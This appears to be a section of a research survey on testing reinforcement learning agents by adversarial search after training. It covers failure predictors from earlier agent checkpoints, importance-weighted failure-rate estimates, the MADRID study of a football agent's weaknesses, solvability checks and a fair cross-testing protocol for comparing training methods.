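An adversarial search starts after training. The evaluator freezes the agent's policy and runs an optimiser that proposes levels, tests the agent on them, and uses the results to propose levels where the agent is more likely to fail. Random sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose levels, so a search can find failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample. However, the number of failures it finds doesn't show how common they are. If a search finds 50 solvable mazes that an agent never solves, such mazes could make up one in a hundred of all solvable mazes or one in a billion.

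Search-based testing is a common way to test software and trained agents, according to *Gimitest* (2026). The methods differ in how they pick the next level. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) uses hill climbing, which makes small changes to a single level, and a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of levels that can include ones the agent failed in training. Both look for levels where a separate classifier predicts a high chance of failure, so the evaluator runs the agent only on promising candidates. In robust reinforcement learning, a field close to UED, *UACER* (2025) fixes the trained agent, trains a dedicated adversary against it, and tests the agent with that adversary.

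### Predicting failures from weaker versions of the agent

A search that learns from an agent's failures has little data if the agent rarely fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem in two simulated tasks, with five agents in each. In the driving task, the agent drives around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, the agent has to keep a human-like body standing from a given starting pose and fails if the body falls. The median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting five failures from that agent would take about 550,000 episodes, whereas training it took fewer than 300,000.

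Uesato and colleagues instead used earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. The training logs already contained the starting condition and outcome of every episode. From these they trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure, given the starting condition, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent's actions contained. The search then repeats three steps until the agent fails:

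1. Draw many random starting conditions, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Run the agent on it once.

The table gives the expected number of episodes to the first failure for the median agent, with the range over the five agents in brackets:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
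| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

The time saving is smaller because the predictor needs training. Including training time, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in the driving task and 61 times faster in the humanoid task.

If the first crash takes five episodes on average, the agent crashes on about one in five of the tracks the search picks. A single crash therefore doesn't show that the agent usually fails on that track.

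Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search for the humanoid, which reruns the starting poses that led to failures in training. In this search, the median agent failed after about 10,000 episodes. However, one agent handled every recorded pose and still failed on others. An agent trained with PLR could also master the levels in its replay store and still have the weakness that made it fail on them earlier, so those levels would be a poor test of the agent.

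The predictor works only if weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one. It could miss a weakness that appears late in training.

### Recovering the failure rate

A search can provide an estimate of how often failures occur if the evaluator knows how strongly it favours each level. Uesato and colleagues drew random levels and accepted level $x$ for testing with probability $f(x)^\alpha$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure and α is usually 1/2 (here it has nothing to do with CVaR). They then gave each failure less weight the more strongly the procedure favoured its level:

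$$\hat P = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{f(x_t)^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tests, $c_t$ is 1 if the agent fails test $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $f(x)^\alpha$ over random levels.

Suppose the predicted chance of failure is 25% on 1% of levels and 0.01% on the rest. The acceptance probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.01, so the risky levels make up about 34% of the tests. A failure on a risky level gets a weight of 2, and a failure on any other level gets a weight of 100. These weights cancel the effect of testing risky levels more often.

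This method needed 750 episodes in the driving task to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. In the humanoid task, it needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. But if the predictor wrongly rates a type of level as safe, that type will rarely appear in the tests, and the estimate will often be too low. Searches that repeatedly modify earlier levels usually can't use this correction, because nobody knows how likely they were to produce a given level.

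The same method can help choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them, because none of the 36 had failed by the end of the evaluation. Using the guided estimates, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

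### An archive of failures in simulated football

A search that stops at the first failure may keep finding the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MADRID, a method for finding a variety of weaknesses. It was used on TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side football in a simulator and outperformed earlier methods by a large margin. Here, a level is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Each test lasts 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match, and ends early if either team scores.

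MADRID stores levels in an archive that divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. There is a separate copy of this grid for each of 51 reference policies, which serve as a comparison for TiZero. After filling some cells with random levels, MADRID repeats these steps:

1. Select a stored level and its reference policy.
2. Mutate the level by shifting the players and the ball at random.
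3. Estimate TiZero's regret on the new level.
4. Store the new level if its cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

New levels compete only with levels where the ball starts in the same part of the pitch, so levels that expose one severe weakness near the goal can't fill the archive.

To estimate regret, MADRID plays the level with TiZero controlling both teams, then replaces TiZero on one team with the reference policy. A goal for that team is worth 1, a goal against it −1, and no goal 0. If $V(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ is the expected result for policy $\pi_A$ against $\pi_B$, with $\pi_R$ the reference policy and $\pi_T$ TiZero, the estimated regret is

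$$V(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

Because the simulator is partly random, MADRID averages this over four repetitions. It ran for 5,000 iterations with three random seeds, and a run took about 8.5 days.

On random levels the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero was generally better than the reference policies. But on about 90% of the levels MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policy scored about 70% of the time. A version of the search that kept the archive but drew every new level at random did almost as well at first and then fell behind, which suggests that mutating levels found earlier matters most later in the search.

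Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-ranking levels and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and its defenders struggled to stop an opponent who walked with the ball. In one position, the whole team ran back towards its own goal and left a single attacker without support.

### What the reference policies can reveal

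No reference policy can do better than the best possible policy $\pi^\star$, so apart from measurement error the estimate is a lower bound on TiZero's true regret:

$$V(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V(\pi_T,\pi_T) \;\le\; V(\pi^\star,\pi_T) - V(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

If TiZero misses a chance that every reference policy also misses, the estimated regret is zero and the search won't favor the level. MADRID's references were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training, which probably share many of its habits, and three bots built into the simulator. A reference policy only has to be better than TiZero on some levels, not overall. The bots exposed TiZero's tendency not to pass because they passed to well-placed teammates more readily. As references, later versions of TiZero generally revealed higher regret than earlier ones.

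The estimate can also be too high for an individual level, because the archive keeps whichever level had the highest estimated regret over four repetitions. Suppose a reference policy and TiZero each score 30% of the time from some position and never concede. The true regret is zero, but about 2.3% of evaluations will give an estimate of 0.75 or more. If 100 such levels compete for one cell, there is a 91% chance that at least one will reach 0.75. Samvelyan and colleagues don't describe retesting the stored levels on fresh episodes, so their average regret estimate is probably too high. The repeated mistakes they saw are better evidence that many of the failures are real.

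### Keeping unsolvable levels out

A search that simply minimises the agent's success rate will find mazes with a sealed goal. The evaluator can prevent this in several ways, each of which can also exclude real failures or let in impossible levels:

| Test of solvability | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Find a path from start to goal | Ignores limits on time, movement and what the agent can see |
| Require another policy to succeed | Excludes solvable levels that no available policy solves |
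| Start from situations in successful episodes | Covers only situations that some agent has reached |
| Train a new agent on that level alone | Costly, and a failed training run doesn't prove the level impossible |

MADRID relies on another policy, much as PAIRED (Dennis and colleagues) relies on its antagonist. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from episodes in which a separately trained agent stayed upright.

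The last option in the table is practical if the evaluator applies it only to levels that the search has already found. If a new agent trained on a single maze learns to reach the goal, the maze is solvable. But the agent may have memorised the route, so its success doesn't show that an agent seeing the maze for the first time could have found the goal.

### How search effort changes the result

Let $p(\theta_i)$ be the agent's true success rate on the $i$-th level that a search tries. The worst success rate after $n$ levels is

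$$m_n = \min_{i \le n} p(\theta_i), \qquad m_{n+1} \le m_n.$$

Trying another level can only decrease the agent's lowest score so far or leave it unchanged. An agent therefore looks more robust if the evaluator stops searching early.

Unequal search effort can reverse the ranking of two agents, even when the search is random. Suppose agent E always fails on 1% of levels and agent F on 0.1%, and both succeed on the rest. If the evaluator tries 50 levels for E and 5,000 for F, the chance of finding a failure is 40% for E and 99.3% for F. About 60% of the time, the evaluator will find a failure only for F and conclude that E is more robust, although E fails ten times as often. With 5,000 levels each, the evaluator would almost certainly find failures in both agents, and both would have a worst score of zero. The number of levels needed to find the first failure would then be a better measure.

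The number of episodes measures only part of a search's effort, because searches also differ in how many candidates they screen before each episode. When Uesato and colleagues screened 10,000 poses before each humanoid test, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure was 33. It fell to 11 when they screened 100,000 poses and rose to 173 when they screened only 1,000.

### A fair comparison of training methods

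A comparison of training methods by adversarial search would need at least the following:

1. **Equal searches.** Every agent faces the same search algorithm, space of levels, solvability test and budget. The budget includes screening, runs of reference policies and any training of a failure predictor.
2. **Repeated searches.** The evaluator searches several times for each training seed, starting from different random levels, because a single search may get stuck.
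3. **Fresh episodes.** The agent plays the levels again after the search, and only these new episodes count towards its score.
4. **Cross-testing.** Every agent also plays the levels found against every other agent.

A search with the same settings can be stronger against some agents than others. If each method's predictor were trained on that method's own logs, the data would be mostly random levels for DR and heavily selected ones for ACCEL. It would be fairer to run saved versions of every agent on the same random levels and train the predictors on those results. MADRID also resembles ACCEL, since both mutate levels and keep those with high estimated regret. ACCEL agents may already have trained on the kinds of level that are easy for MADRID to find, so an evaluator should include at least one search that works differently from all the training methods.

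Cross-testing answers the objection that worst-case scores compare agents on different levels. It can also expose a weak search. Consider two hypothetical agents and their success rates on fresh episodes:

| Levels | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| 100 found against G | 5% | 80% |
| 100 found against H | 10% | 40% |

H solves most of the levels that G fails, while G fails on both sets, so H is better on the levels found so far. If H had scored 3% on the levels found against G, its 40% on the levels found against H would mainly show that the search against H had missed worse failures. Comparing the agents on the first row alone would be unfair to G, because the search picked those levels for G's failures. Comparing them on levels found against a third agent avoids this problem.

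The amount of computation would be manageable in fast simulators. Five methods with ten training seeds each give 50 agents, and three searches per agent that each contribute 20 levels give 3,000 levels. Testing every agent on every level for 100 episodes takes 15 million episodes, or at most 3.75 billion steps if an episode lasts up to 250 steps. That is slightly fewer steps than Mead and colleagues used to train a single DR agent.

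### An example of cross-testing

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of this kind in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, though not with UED agents. They studied four variants of an algorithm that evolves both sides of a two-sided game, such as one between a fast cat that turns slowly and a slower mouse that can turn instantly. The variants differ in how they choose the opponents the next generation faces. Ranking and Pareto use the results of a small tournament, which takes extra matches. Anne and colleagues gave the other two variants, Behavior and Random, more matches elsewhere so that every run used 1.5 million in total.

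They ran each variant 20 times and kept 50 players per side from each run. Every player then met all 4,000 opponents, including those from other runs and variants, for 16 million matches per game. A player's score in a match lies between 0 and 1, the two sides' scores add up to 1, and a score above 0.5 is a win. One of their six measures, robustness, takes a player's worst score against any opponent and reports the best such value in the set. The table gives medians over the 20 runs:

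| Cat and mouse | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest win rate of any cat | 57% | 53% | 42% | 40% |
| Robustness of cats | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Highest win rate of any mouse | 87% | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Robustness of mice | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The best mice beat most cats, but in a typical run every mouse lost heavily to at least one cat. A mouse tested only against cats from its own run might not have faced that cat. In the video game Pong, robustness was zero for all four variants, although their win rates differed. With so many opponents, nearly every player meets one it can't score against, so the worst result no longer distinguishes between methods. The same could happen with a large pool of levels, so a comparison of agents should also report average success on the pool.

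### No search-based comparison of UED methods so far

A search of preprints found no study that compares several UED methods by adversarial search after training, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Rutherford and colleagues call their 2024 protocol adversarial, but it samples levels at random and doesn't use an optimiser to look for failures. Its CVaR scores therefore don't show what an adversarial search would find.

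The closest comparison is in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), which tested agents trained with DR, minimax, the regret objective from PAIRED, and its own method, FARR. FARR trains against the hardest settings on which some policy can reach a chosen return, and it penalises the adversary for proposing anything harder. Lanier and colleagues listed the feasible settings, ran each agent for 100 episodes on every one, and reported the lowest average return, rather than searching for failures.

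One task used to test FARR is a small platform surrounded by lava, with a goal that the agent can't see. Most possible goal positions are in the lava, so the agent can't reach them without a penalty. An agent that searches the platform for such a goal loses 20 points over an episode, while one that steps into the lava loses about 15. Agents trained with DR or minimax therefore learned to jump straight into the lava, even when the goal was on the platform. Training with regret produced mostly reachable goals but still gave a lower worst-case return than FARR.

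In the other three tasks, simulated robots must move while random forces push them. Two numbers determine the distribution of the forces, and Lanier and colleagues tested 11 values of each, for 121 combinations. To decide which were feasible, they trained seven new agents on each combination. FARR produced robust agents across the return thresholds they tried, while DR and regret did so only at some. Part of FARR's lead comes from the choice of measure, because FARR trains for the worst return on feasible settings and the regret objective does not.

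Checking every setting on a grid avoids unequal search effort, but it can miss failures between the grid points. It is also practical only for very small spaces, since ten parameters with 11 values each give about 26 billion combinations.
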